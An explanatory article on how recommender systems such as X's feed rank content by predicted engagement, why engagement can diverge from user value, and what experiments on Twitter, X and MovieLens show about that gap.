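# Recommender objectives beyond engagement, and when to pay for human assessment of user value

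## How a recommender ranks items and learns from behaviour

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each person from a pool too large for anyone to look through. The items may be social media posts, videos, songs, news stories or products. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can work without a query. Most large recommenders learn what to pick from behaviour that the platform records, such as clicks, likes, shares and minutes watched. These are engagement signals, which are behaviours that a recommender can count without asking users anything.

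User value is how good a recommendation was for the person who received it, and logs don't record it directly. An operator can guess at it cheaply from engagement signals, or ask the user or a rater to assess it, which takes money or time or interrupts the user. Research on recommender objectives beyond engagement covers what a recommender should aim at if clicks are a poor guide, and how many human assessments are worth collecting.

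### From the pool to the screen

Most commercial recommenders work in much the same way. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives a simplified description, drawing on the knowledge of coauthors who build such systems. A moderation process first removes items that break the platform's rules. When someone opens the app, a fast and deliberately rough search narrows the remaining pool, which can contain billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit that person at that moment. A ranking model then scores each candidate, and the system keeps those with the highest scores. Many systems then re-rank these items by comparing them with one another, so that the user does not get ten versions of the same story.

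X (formerly Twitter) is a useful case because outsiders can read much of its code. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) describes it as the only major social network to have opened parts of its recommender, though the researchers in the article complained that the January 2026 release revealed little about how the feed works. Later releases contained more. According to the description that X (2026) attached to its code in May, candidate posts come from two sources. A store named Thunder holds recent posts from accounts the user follows. A machine-learning system named Phoenix searches everyone else's posts. It converts the user's history and each post into strings of numbers, then fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, stale posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts.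 A transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies chatbots, then scores the rest.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. The extra 15 can replace posts that a final visibility check removes. These details deserve some caution because they come from a blog post whose author traced the August 2026 code with an AI system's help.

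### The scoring formula

The ranking model at X does not estimate whether a post will be good for the user. It estimates what the user will do. X's May description lists fifteen possible actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering on the post and following its author. Four of the fifteen are unwelcome: tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. (JOPR counted about sixty predictions in the August code.) The system then applies its scoring formula, the rule that turns all these predictions into one number:

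score = sum, over all actions, of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Unwelcome actions have negative weights, so a high chance that a user will report a post lowers its ranking. According to Stray and colleagues, this kind of weighted combination is typical of the industry and usually includes other factors, such as the credibility of a news source.

In August 2026 X published the weights as well. Kumari, citing TechCrunch in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reported that this release was 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one. X still withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. The positive weights below come from Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026), which cites Business Insider for them, and the negative weights come from Business Today's *X reveals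 what makes posts go viral*. All are approximate.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sharing by copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting | −59 |
| Reporting | −234 |

The weights in the table multiply the model's predictions for one viewer, and the formula doesn't include the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. As JOPR explains, it is therefore a mistake to read the weights as points per action, as in the circulated claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Reports are also very rare, so a predicted report needs a huge weight to affect the score.

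As an invented example, suppose the model gives a post a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply, a 0.2% chance of a copied link and a 0.01% chance of a report. Its score is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.04 − 0.023, or about 0.117. A second post has a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply, and the same chances of a copied link and a report. It scores 0.187 and ranks above the first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If its chance of a report rises to 0.05%, its score drops to 0.093 and it ranks below the first.

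X adjusts the sum before it sorts the posts. According to JOPR, a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75% of its score. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%, with later posts keeping less, down to a floor of 25%.

Designers usually choose these weights by how strong a signal of value they think each type of interaction is, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a 2020 workshop with researchers, journalists and platform staff. They also change the weights over time. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that Twitter's 2023 formula gave a reply the same weight as 27 retweets or 54 likes. By August 2026, a reply weighed only 10 times as much as a like. Platforms in general make smaller changes more often, as the Knight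 First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of X's successive releases by a user named Mick, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by late 2026, and a like was weighted at 0.708. The table therefore shows the weights at only one point in time.

Stray and colleagues define engagement as a set of behaviours, produced in the ordinary course of using a platform, that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. An engagement score is therefore a cheap proxy that the system optimises in place of that value. The formula contains no check on whether the proxy is good.

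### What the log records

Once the list is on the screen, the platform logs the user, the item, its position, whether the user clicked, and how many seconds went by. Each line of the log can serve as a training example. For instance, the model may have predicted a 7% chance of a click, and the log records whether the click happened. Retraining adjusts the model's internal settings so that, over millions of such lines, its predictions come closer to what people did. The retrained model ranks the next lists, and people's responses to those lists are used in the next round of training.

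X relies heavily on learning from behaviour. Its May description says that the company removed every hand-engineered feature (information that an engineer selects for the model, such as a post's age) and that the transformer now determines relevance from each user's engagement history. The model uses past behaviour to predict further behaviour. More data of this kind improves the predictions, but the operator cannot use it to determine whether the behaviour was worth predicting.

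The log is also limited to responses to items that the recommender showed.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is what users deliberately tell the system, for example by giving a film four stars, answering a survey or tapping "not interested". Implicit feedback is what the system gathers from things users do for their own reasons, such as opening a story or watching a video to the end. Explicit feedback can come from observing people as well as from asking them. Stray and colleagues point out that a thumbs-up is both a logged behaviour and a deliberate message to the algorithm.

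Early recommenders relied on explicit ratings. GroupLens, one of the first, helped people in the mid-1990s cope with the volume of posts on Usenet, then the main discussion forum on the internet. It asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix's early systems used star ratings in the same way. According to Partnership on AI, designers turned to clicks and purchases because it was hard to get people to rate every post they read or every film they watched. By the mid-2000s, Google News was using readers' click histories to choose stories for them.

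Recommenders collect far more behavioural data than ratings, because every showing of an item yields a record, even when the user ignores it, whereas a rating exists only if someone takes the trouble to give one. Stray and colleagues put the volume of behavioural data many orders of magnitude above that of surveys and paid annotation. People who ran recommenders told the Partnership on AI workshop that only one or two percent of their users ever adjusted a control. Even if ten times as many did, the system would still have to rank items for most users without that input.

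Explicit feedback still counts, as the −43 weight on "not interested" shows. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the similarly heavy weight in Twitter's 2023 formula because users could improve their feeds by spending some time marking what they did not want. For users who never tap the button, though, the formula uses a prediction of whether they will, and the model can learn to make that prediction only from people who do tap it. Platforms also survey small samples of users and train models to predict the answers.

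### Learning by trial

A recommender that shows only items it already scores highly learns little about the rest. A new post by an unknown author has almost no history, so its score is little better than a guess. If that score is too low, the system won't show the post and so can't collect the responses that would correct it. The remedy is exploration, which means showing an item partly to learn how people respond to it. JOPR found an example in X's August code. The system can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to about the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed.

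Statisticians study a simplified version of this dilemma called the bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines whose average payouts she does not know, and she wants as much total reward as possible. Each pull gives her a reward and some information about that machine only. She can keep pulling the machine that has paid best so far, or try another that may well pay less today but may turn out to be better than she thought. In a recommender, the machines are items, a pull is showing an item to a user, and the reward is whatever number the designers chose to feed in. X's code contains an optional bandit, off by default according to JOPR, for choosing which little-seen post to try. It estimates the rate at which people like each post.

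How much a learner should try unfamiliar options depends on the horizon, which is the number of decisions it has left. With five pulls left, testing an unfamiliar slot machine uses one pull and can improve at most the other four. With a million left, the same test uses a negligible share of the pulls. Regret measures the total reward lost by not choosing the best option from the start. If the best machine pays 10 cents a pull on average and another pays 6, each pull of the other adds 4 cents of regret. A learner that starts out ignorant can't avoid some regret, but a good method keeps the total small.

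### Two articles in a reading app

The following example and its numbers are invented. A reading app has one slot at the top of its screen and two articles that could fill it. Readers click on an alarming news story 10% of the times the app shows it, and on an explainer 6% of the time. Suppose that, if asked later after time to reflect, these readers would value a click on the alarming story at 0.1 units and a click on the explainer at 0.5. This considered answer is called a reflective judgement. The unit is arbitrary, and a headline that nobody clicks has a value of zero.

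| | Alarming story | Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per showing | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Value per click, on reflection | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value per showing | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Ranking by clicks puts the alarming story on top. Ranking by user value puts the explainer on top, by three to one.

Suppose the app treats the slot as a bandit problem with clicks as the reward. After 50 showings of each article, the expected totals are five clicks for the alarming story and three for the explainer, but the explainer will have at least as many clicks by chance about 29% of the time. After 1,000 showings of each, chance is very unlikely to hide the difference, and the app settles on the story. Over the next 10,000 showings, its regret in clicks is zero, but the story produces 100 units of user value where the explainer would have produced 300, a regret of 200. Further exploration would not reduce that regret,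 because it would only refine estimates of click rates that are already accurate.

A scoring formula that accounts for the value of each click would help. The explainer is the better choice whenever a click on it is worth more than about 1.67 times a click on the story (10 divided by 6), so rough estimates of the two values would be enough to rank the articles correctly. But the app's log contains only the clicks in the first row of the table. It won't contain the 0.1 or the 0.5 unless somebody asks the readers.

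## Why people click on things they do not value

Readers of the invented app clicked most on the article they valued least. This is partly because readers decide whether to click after seeing a headline and a picture, and find out what the article is like only afterwards, so a click measures how good the article looked. Headlines can mislead because the person who wants the click usually writes them. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) notes that most platforms rely on vendors for descriptions, including the photographs of Airbnb rentals and the titles and thumbnails of YouTube videos.

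What users do after a click can help an operator detect items they did not value. A reader who feels cheated closes the page within seconds, and a reader whom the same publisher has fooled several times stops clicking. This evidence is useful where people know the source, or where the scoring formula puts little weight on the click itself. It is less useful in a feed full of strangers' posts, and relying on it assumes that people stop reading or watching once an item is no longer worth their time.

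### Wanting one more

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) questions the assumption that people value what they choose, using the example of a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it out of reach.

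Their model applies this to a feed. The platform in the model has no advertising to sell and wants only to make its users happy, but it observes only what they do. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self (the paper labels them system 1 and system 2). If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, taking into account the time that the impulsive self is likely to waste. The model measures welfare from the reflective self's point of view, using four quantities:

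- *v* is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

A session has two phases. During the first, the reflective self gains *v* − *W* per item, for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items. It then has had enough, but the impulsive self carries on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. These extra items bring no value and each costs *W*. Hence:

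expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If expected welfare is negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero. The table shows the results for invented values, with *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5.

| Moreishness (p) | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
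| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.81 | – | – | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

An operator who can see only session length will think the product keeps improving as *p* rises to 0.8. By then sessions have tripled, but users get nothing out of them, and if *p* rises slightly further, they quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves users with zero welfare.

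Longer sessions can also come with higher welfare. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises from 0.5 to two thirds, the average session again grows from two items to three, but welfare rises from 4 to 6. Sessions of the same length in the table's second row give a welfare of 3. The operator can't tell from session length alone which of these changes it has made.

Moreishness is not always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that *v* equals 3 + *p* instead of staying at 3. Welfare then rises to a peak of about 4.2 when *p* is 0.29 and falls after that, but sessions keep getting longer until *p* is about 0.85. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare only over part of this range. The paper also identifies a mismatch that doesn't depend on an impulsive self. People may spend longer on a series of instructional videos because the platform didn't offer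 them one short video that would have taught them what they needed.

The most doubtful premise is that the reflective self is right. Kleinberg and colleagues start from its perspective without arguing that it is always the better judge. A commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* imagined a recommender that followed people's considered judgements, removed all the "unvirtuous fun", and became so dull that people stopped using it. If the extra items give some pleasure that users later discount, the table overstates the loss. But those items would be a net gain only if the pleasure were worth more than *W*, the value of doing something else.

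### Predicting behaviour in the hope of learning a mental state

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) generalise this difficulty in *The Inversion Problem*. An inversion problem is the problem of inferring a mental state, such as a preference, from data on behaviour alone. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's crew can measure how long a sound takes to return, but they need physics to convert that time into a distance, because the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring a preference from clicks similarly requires some account of why people click, which more click data can't supply.

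The same thing happens in medicine. Developers usually train software for reading X-rays on radiologists' diagnoses, so it learns to predict what a radiologist would say, including the mistakes radiologists make when tired. Errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. A hospital wants the radiologist's expertise without the fatigue, but the training data usually don't record how long each radiologist had been working.

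*The Inversion Problem* cites an audit which found that Facebook's main feed gave lower rankings to posts from friends of another race or religion, even though users said on reflection that they valued those posts equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. The article concludes that the feed had learned from quick, automatic reactions. This fits with a laboratory experiment in which time pressure seemed to increase the bias. But the article also notes that automatic choices can serve people better than deliberate ones in familiar, predictable situations.

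Operators can measure more than clicks. Reading a piece to the end or commenting on it usually takes more thought than clicking, so a wide gap between clicks and completed reads is a warning that people may not value what they click on. According to the article, these more deliberate signals are less biased but still not free of bias, and going beyond them requires assumptions about human psychology. Partial corrections can still help a good deal. Search engines, for example, improved once engineers corrected for people's tendency to click on results near the top.

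### One behaviour with several meanings

Even a deliberate action can be hard to interpret. Someone who replies to a post may be delighted, furious or asking a question. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) uses retweets as an example. An author can earn plain retweets by improving a post, perhaps with careful fact-checking. An author can earn quote retweets, in which people add their own comment, with less effort by being offensive or sensational. A formula that counts both kinds alike rewards either strategy. X's August 2026 formula counts them separately, but it gives a predicted quote five times the weight of a plain repost.

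Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pleased reply indicates a gain of one unit of value and an angry reply a loss of one unit. If 20% of the replies to a recipe are angry, its average reply indicates a gain of 0.6. If 70% of the replies to a political post are angry, its average reply indicates a loss of 0.4. A ranking formula with a single positive weight on replies will promote both posts. People also differ, and Kleinberg and colleagues remark that only some have trouble resisting nuts.

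Mixed motives would matter little if every item drew the same mix, because a reply would then have the same average value everywhere and designers could weight replies accordingly. When the mix varies, designers can try to infer it from the topic or the wording of the reply, but knowing that a user is angry does not tell them whether the post was worth seeing. Vendrov and Nixon warn that a recommender built to avoid anger could suppress justified anger, such as anger at failures to plan for Hurricane Katrina.

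### Picking the highest score

An engagement score reflects both user value and other things. Ranking makes the other things matter more, because a recommender shows people only the highest-scoring items.

Suppose an app has 100 articles. Ten are good, worth 3 units each to a reader, and the other 90 are ordinary, worth 1 unit each. One in ten articles in each group has a sensational headline, which adds 3 to its engagement score but nothing to its value. Every other article's score equals its value.

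| Type of article | Number | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, sensational headline | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Ordinary, sensational headline | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Good, plain headline | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary, plain headline | 81 | 1 | 1 |

Across the whole pool, the score looks reasonable. It overstates value by only 0.3 on average, and its correlation with value is about 0.55 (where 1 would be a perfect match). But when the app picks the ten articles with the highest scores, it gets all ten sensational headlines. Their average score is 4.2, but their average value is 1.2, the same as would be expected from ten articles picked at random. Nine of the ten good articles are not shown.

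This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An item can reach the top because it is valuable or because its score overstates its value, and the stronger the competition, the more likely it is that the top item's score is an overstatement. In the example, this happens even though nobody has cheated and the score measures engagement correctly.

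That example is extreme, and choosing by an imperfect score usually beats choosing at random. Suppose instead that value and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with the same spread. The highest-scoring item's true value is then, on average, half its score. With ten candidates, the winner has an average score of about 2.2 (in standard deviations of value) and an average value of 1.1. With 1,000 candidates, these averages rise to 4.6 and 2.3. The larger pool doubles the overstatement, but readers still get something better. Choosing by score serves readers badly when a few items have very large errors, as in the table, or when the features that raise engagement also lower value.

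### Creators respond to the formula

The sensational headlines in the table were there by chance. In practice, people who make content learn what a recommender rewards and produce more of it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues study this with a version of the bandit problem that they call the strategic click-bandit. A platform repeatedly recommends one of several items. Each item has a true value *μ* between 0 and 1, which its vendor cannot change, and a click rate *s*, which the vendor sets by choosing how to describe it. The platform gets a noisy reading of the true value only after a click. Vendors want as many clicks as possible. The platform wants clicks on good items, but it also loses when the description promises more or less than the item delivers. One of the payoffs the authors consider for the platform is:

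payoff per recommendation = sμ − λ(s − μ)²

Here *λ* is the weight on mismatch. If *λ* = 5 and the best item has a true value of 0.8, the platform prefers that the item's click rate be 0.88, which gives the platform a payoff of 0.672. The vendor prefers a click rate of 1, which reduces the platform's payoff to 0.6.

Suppose the platform already knows every item's true value and always recommends the best one. The best item's vendor keeps the slot however much she exaggerates, so she raises the click rate to 1. Choosing items by their payoff after exaggeration would not help in this example. If the runner-up has a true value of 0.7, the most the platform can get from it is about 0.515, which is still less than the 0.6 it gets from the best item. Under either rule, the platform loses 0.072 on every recommendation. (The paper states a loss of at least 0.1 for this example, but its formula gives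 the smaller figure.) Better learning cannot stop this loss, because the platform already knows the items' true values.

A credible threat of removal does discourage vendors from exaggerating. An algorithm called UCB-S permanently drops an item once the evidence shows that its click rate is out of line with its true value. It was tested in a simulation where four vendors adjusted their click rates over 20 periods of 50,000 recommendations each. Under a standard bandit algorithm, all four click rates stayed close to 1. Under UCB-S, the vendor of the best item settled near the rate that the platform wanted, while vendors of weaker items, who had less to lose, exaggerated more. UCB-S performed poorly at first because it dropped vendors before they had adapted. It also requires measuring value after the click, so an operator that has only engagement signals can't use it.

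Engagement also rewards good content, which is the main argument against pessimism about what creators will produce. Immorlica and colleagues model creators who can raise engagement through quality, which takes a lot of effort, or through tricks such as clickbait, which take little effort but annoy users. Users reject content that leaves them worse off than their alternatives, so a creator who adds tricks must eventually add quality to keep the audience, and the two rise together. The researchers looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users and found that angrier tweets tended to have more likes, with a weak correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. This evidence is thin because likes, their measure of quality, are also an engagement signal.

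Even if quality does rise, users may not benefit. In a simple version of the model, a user's net benefit is a baseline of 1, plus quality, minus tricks. A creator who uses 3 units of tricks needs 2 units of quality to bring the net benefit up to zero, and has no reason to supply more. If the platform instead recommends items at random, effort no longer wins creators extra views, so they invest in neither quality nor tricks. The user then gets the baseline of 1 and is better off despite the lower quality. The paper proves that engagement-based ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendations. It also finds that making tricks harder to use can reduce the average quality of what people consume, because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to offset them.

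### The defence from revealed preference

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. On this view, someone who kept scrolling when they could have closed the app preferred to scroll. The approach favors choices over survey answers as evidence because spending an evening watching television means giving up other uses of that time, and answering a survey question requires no such sacrifice.

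A commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's essay who worked on Netflix's recommender defended recommending what people watch rather than what they say they want. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows, and the commenter asked what their true preference would be if Netflix followed their stated preferences and more of them cancelled. The commenter was also certain that people would prefer Netflix's and YouTube's recommendations to a random selection. Another commenter was less sure, having tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than intended. This is a problem for the defence because watching the videos and trying to turn off the recommendations are both choices, and they suggest conflicting preferences.

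The defence works under some conditions. Using the two-selves model, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and every item is worth roughly the same. People must also know what they are choosing. Someone who picks the next episode of a familiar series, or looks up a repair video and watches it to the end, probably does reveal a preference. The inference is much less safe for a stranger's post with a provocative headline, or for the fortieth short video in a row. In every case, the choice reveals a preference only among the options the recommender showed.

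A skeptic can accept all of these mechanisms and still think the gap between what people click on and what they value is small in practice. Vendrov and Nixon conceded in a note added in 2021 that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative".

### The defence that dissatisfied users leave

The Netflix commenter also argued that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not hours watched, so as long as people pay for what they want, the company has a reason to provide it. More generally, a platform that gives people nothing of value should lose its users.

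Users in the two-selves model know how their sessions turn out on average and can stay away. That option keeps their welfare from falling below zero but does not raise it above zero. At a moreishness of 0.8 in the first table, users keep coming back even though they get none of the 4 units of welfare that less moreish content would give them. Creators in the model of Immorlica and colleagues also stop at the point where users are only just willing to stay.

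Poor alternatives further weaken the user's threat to quit. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.5 in the same example, because a user's friends are all on one platform or there is little else to do, the operator can lengthen the average session from 6 items to 12 before the user quits.

Delayed regret weakens it in another way, since people can only act on the losses they notice. If moreishness is 0.85, the average session runs 5.7 items too long, and the user loses about 1.7 units by opening the app. A user who thinks she overruns by only half that much expects to gain about 1.2 units, so she opens the app again the next day. She may not even make that decision if a friend sends her a link and the feed starts from there.

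Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out habit, though they cite research suggesting that it may play a major part in overconsumption. If each session makes the next one harder to resist, a user can recognise that the app is a waste of time and still struggle to stop.

Being able to leave protects users more when they pay a regular bill, can switch to a similar service, and feel any regret before the next payment is due. Departures also give the operator information that session length does not. When some users have better alternatives than others, rising moreishness drives some of them away, while those who remain have longer sessions. An operator that tracks the number of daily users as well as session length can notice this before most users have left.

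## What experiments show about the gap

Models can explain why people might click on things they do not value, but only data can show how much this matters. Ideal data would include both what a recommender chose for someone based on past engagement and what that person said about each choice, but few studies have both. Other researchers have altered people's feeds, or offered people money to leave a platform, and compared what people did with what they said.

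Many of the results are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much answers vary from person to person. A shift of 0.2 SD is small and would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 58th percentile.

### Twitter users judge their own feeds

The most direct evidence comes from *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), a study of Twitter conducted in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users from a website that pays research participants. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked for each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, as in the reverse-chronological feed that Twitter offered as an alternative to the ranking.

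Participants then saw the tweets from both lists in random order. For each tweet they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, and the researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. Some people took part up to four times, for a total of 1,730 completed surveys. The averages in the table come from the supplement to the paper's preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), which also reports that each survey took about half an hour and cost $10, or a little over 50 cents per tweet.

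| | Chronological feed | Engagement ranking | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.507 | 0.526 | +0.06 SD |
| Political tweets only | 0.519 | 0.465 | −0.18 SD |

All four averages are about halfway between "indifferent" and "yes", so people mostly wanted what they got from either feed. The differences are small. The drop for political tweets is equivalent to about one in twenty of them moving from "yes" to "indifferent". The ranking still did slightly better overall, so its non-political tweets were probably a little more welcome than those in the chronological feed.

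Even so, this is a poor result for the ranking, because a chronological feed makes no attempt to pick the best tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological feed. The ranking therefore got much more of people's attention but barely improved on the chronological feed at showing them what they said they wanted, and it did worse on politics.

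The political tweets that engagement ranking picked were also much angrier. Readers rated the writers' anger 0.75 SD higher than in the chronological feed, and their own anger after reading 0.37 SD higher. Across all tweets, the share expressing hostility towards the other political side rose from about 8.5% to 11.6%, and readers felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD). They also felt slightly happier (by 0.12 SD).

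### Re-ranking by what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed based on the survey answers. They took the ten tweets with the best answers from the twenty or so each participant had judged, breaking ties at random, so the feed was bound to score well on stated preference. It also contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than Twitter's ranking. Readers' own feelings changed in the same direction. The tweets were also less partisan and less often hostile.

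Ranking tweets by readers' stated preferences made the feed less partisan and hostile, but almost entirely by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. An operator that ranked purely by stated preference could therefore end up showing people more of the politics they already agree with. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the stated-preference feed and Twitter's own.

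This differs from the Facebook audit cited in *The Inversion Problem*, in which users, on reflection, valued posts from friends of another race or religion as much as posts from their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly considered. If so, more time to think would not remove it, and an operator that wanted to counteract it would need a reason other than user value.

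When the researchers broke ties in the simulated feed in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained far less hostility and did not show readers more tweets from their own side. Ties are common when there are only three possible answers, so a tie-breaking rule can change a feed considerably without overriding anyone's stated preference.

The simulation was exploratory and used a tiny pool of tweets. Twitter had selected half of them for predicted engagement, so civil tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. They also had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. A survey answer takes more thought than a click, but someone paid to judge twenty tweets in a row is unlikely to reflect fully on each.

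The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. People often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and authors write with the ranking in mind, so the ranking influences the chronological feed too. This could make the measured gap too small.

### Which kinds of engagement agree with people's values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied X a year and a half later. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and compared each person's stated values with those expressed in posts, using a standard list of 19 values that includes caring, tradition and the security of society. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the posts for these values.

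The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. The values in posts from accounts people followed correlated moderately with their own values (0.30). The values that X's ranking tended to promote from among those posts correlated slightly negatively with users' own (−0.15). The ranking favoured posts about conforming to rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (about −0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

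Epstein and colleagues also recorded what participants did over the next 24 hours:

| Action | Agreement with own values, Democrats | Agreement with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People seem to like and repost what they agree with, and to reply partly to argue. X's formula gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like, so the researchers suspect a loop in which people argue with a post, their replies count as interest, and they are shown more posts like it. They did not test this explanation experimentally. The data on people's own engagement also cover only 961 actions by 149 participants, and replies made up just 6.8% of engagement.

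A clash of values also does not prove that a post was unwelcome, since someone who cares more about nature than national security may still want to read about a war. The study is therefore better evidence of which engagement signals reflect agreement than of how much people valued their feeds.

### An earlier experiment with films

Political posts could be a special case, since people have unusual reasons to engage with opinions they detest. *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (Zhao, Harper and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment with films, a less contentious subject, on MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get recommendations. In 2017 the researchers randomly assigned 1,508 volunteers to one of six recommenders and followed each person for a month.

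One recommender learned to predict star ratings, and another learned to predict positive actions. An action counted as positive if the user clicked on a film for details, added it to a wishlist or rated it at least four stars out of five. It counted as negative if the user tapped "not interested" or gave the film 3.5 stars or fewer.

| | Trained on ratings | Trained on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 |
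| Further pages of films browsed per user | 41.8 | 72.6 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Average satisfaction score | 2.89 | 3.03 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one in satisfaction. Training on actions doubled the rate of positive responses, but negative responses rose faster. Browsing rose by 74%. Users who browsed more pages on MovieLens tended to be less satisfied, and Zhao and colleagues treat browsing as effort that a good recommender should save people, although many operators would welcome the increase.

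Engagement rose by a large, easily measured amount, while any rise in satisfaction was too small for the survey to detect. The survey collected only about 60 answers per question for each recommender, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement, and its result does not prove that the two recommenders were equally good.

Two of the other recommenders were designed as possible remedies. One combined the predicted rating with the predicted action and kept learning from users' responses. It kept the increase in front-page visits without significantly increasing further browsing, though negative actions remained common. The other aimed to bring people back within a week, but it did not significantly change how often they returned. Users also tended to rate its recommendations as less accurate and less attractive than those based on ratings.

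### Showing people less hostility

The Twitter audit found that people prefer fewer angry political posts, but operators may hesitate to remove them if doing so reduces engagement. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested the effects on X during the 2024 US election campaign.

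The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group for seven days. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. The extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed in one trial, with 727 people, and added more of them in a separate trial, with 529 people. Each trial had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

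People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale of 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported 5 points less anger and nearly 4 points less sadness, again out of 100, and those who saw more reported similar increases. These emotional effects did not appear in the survey after the experiment.

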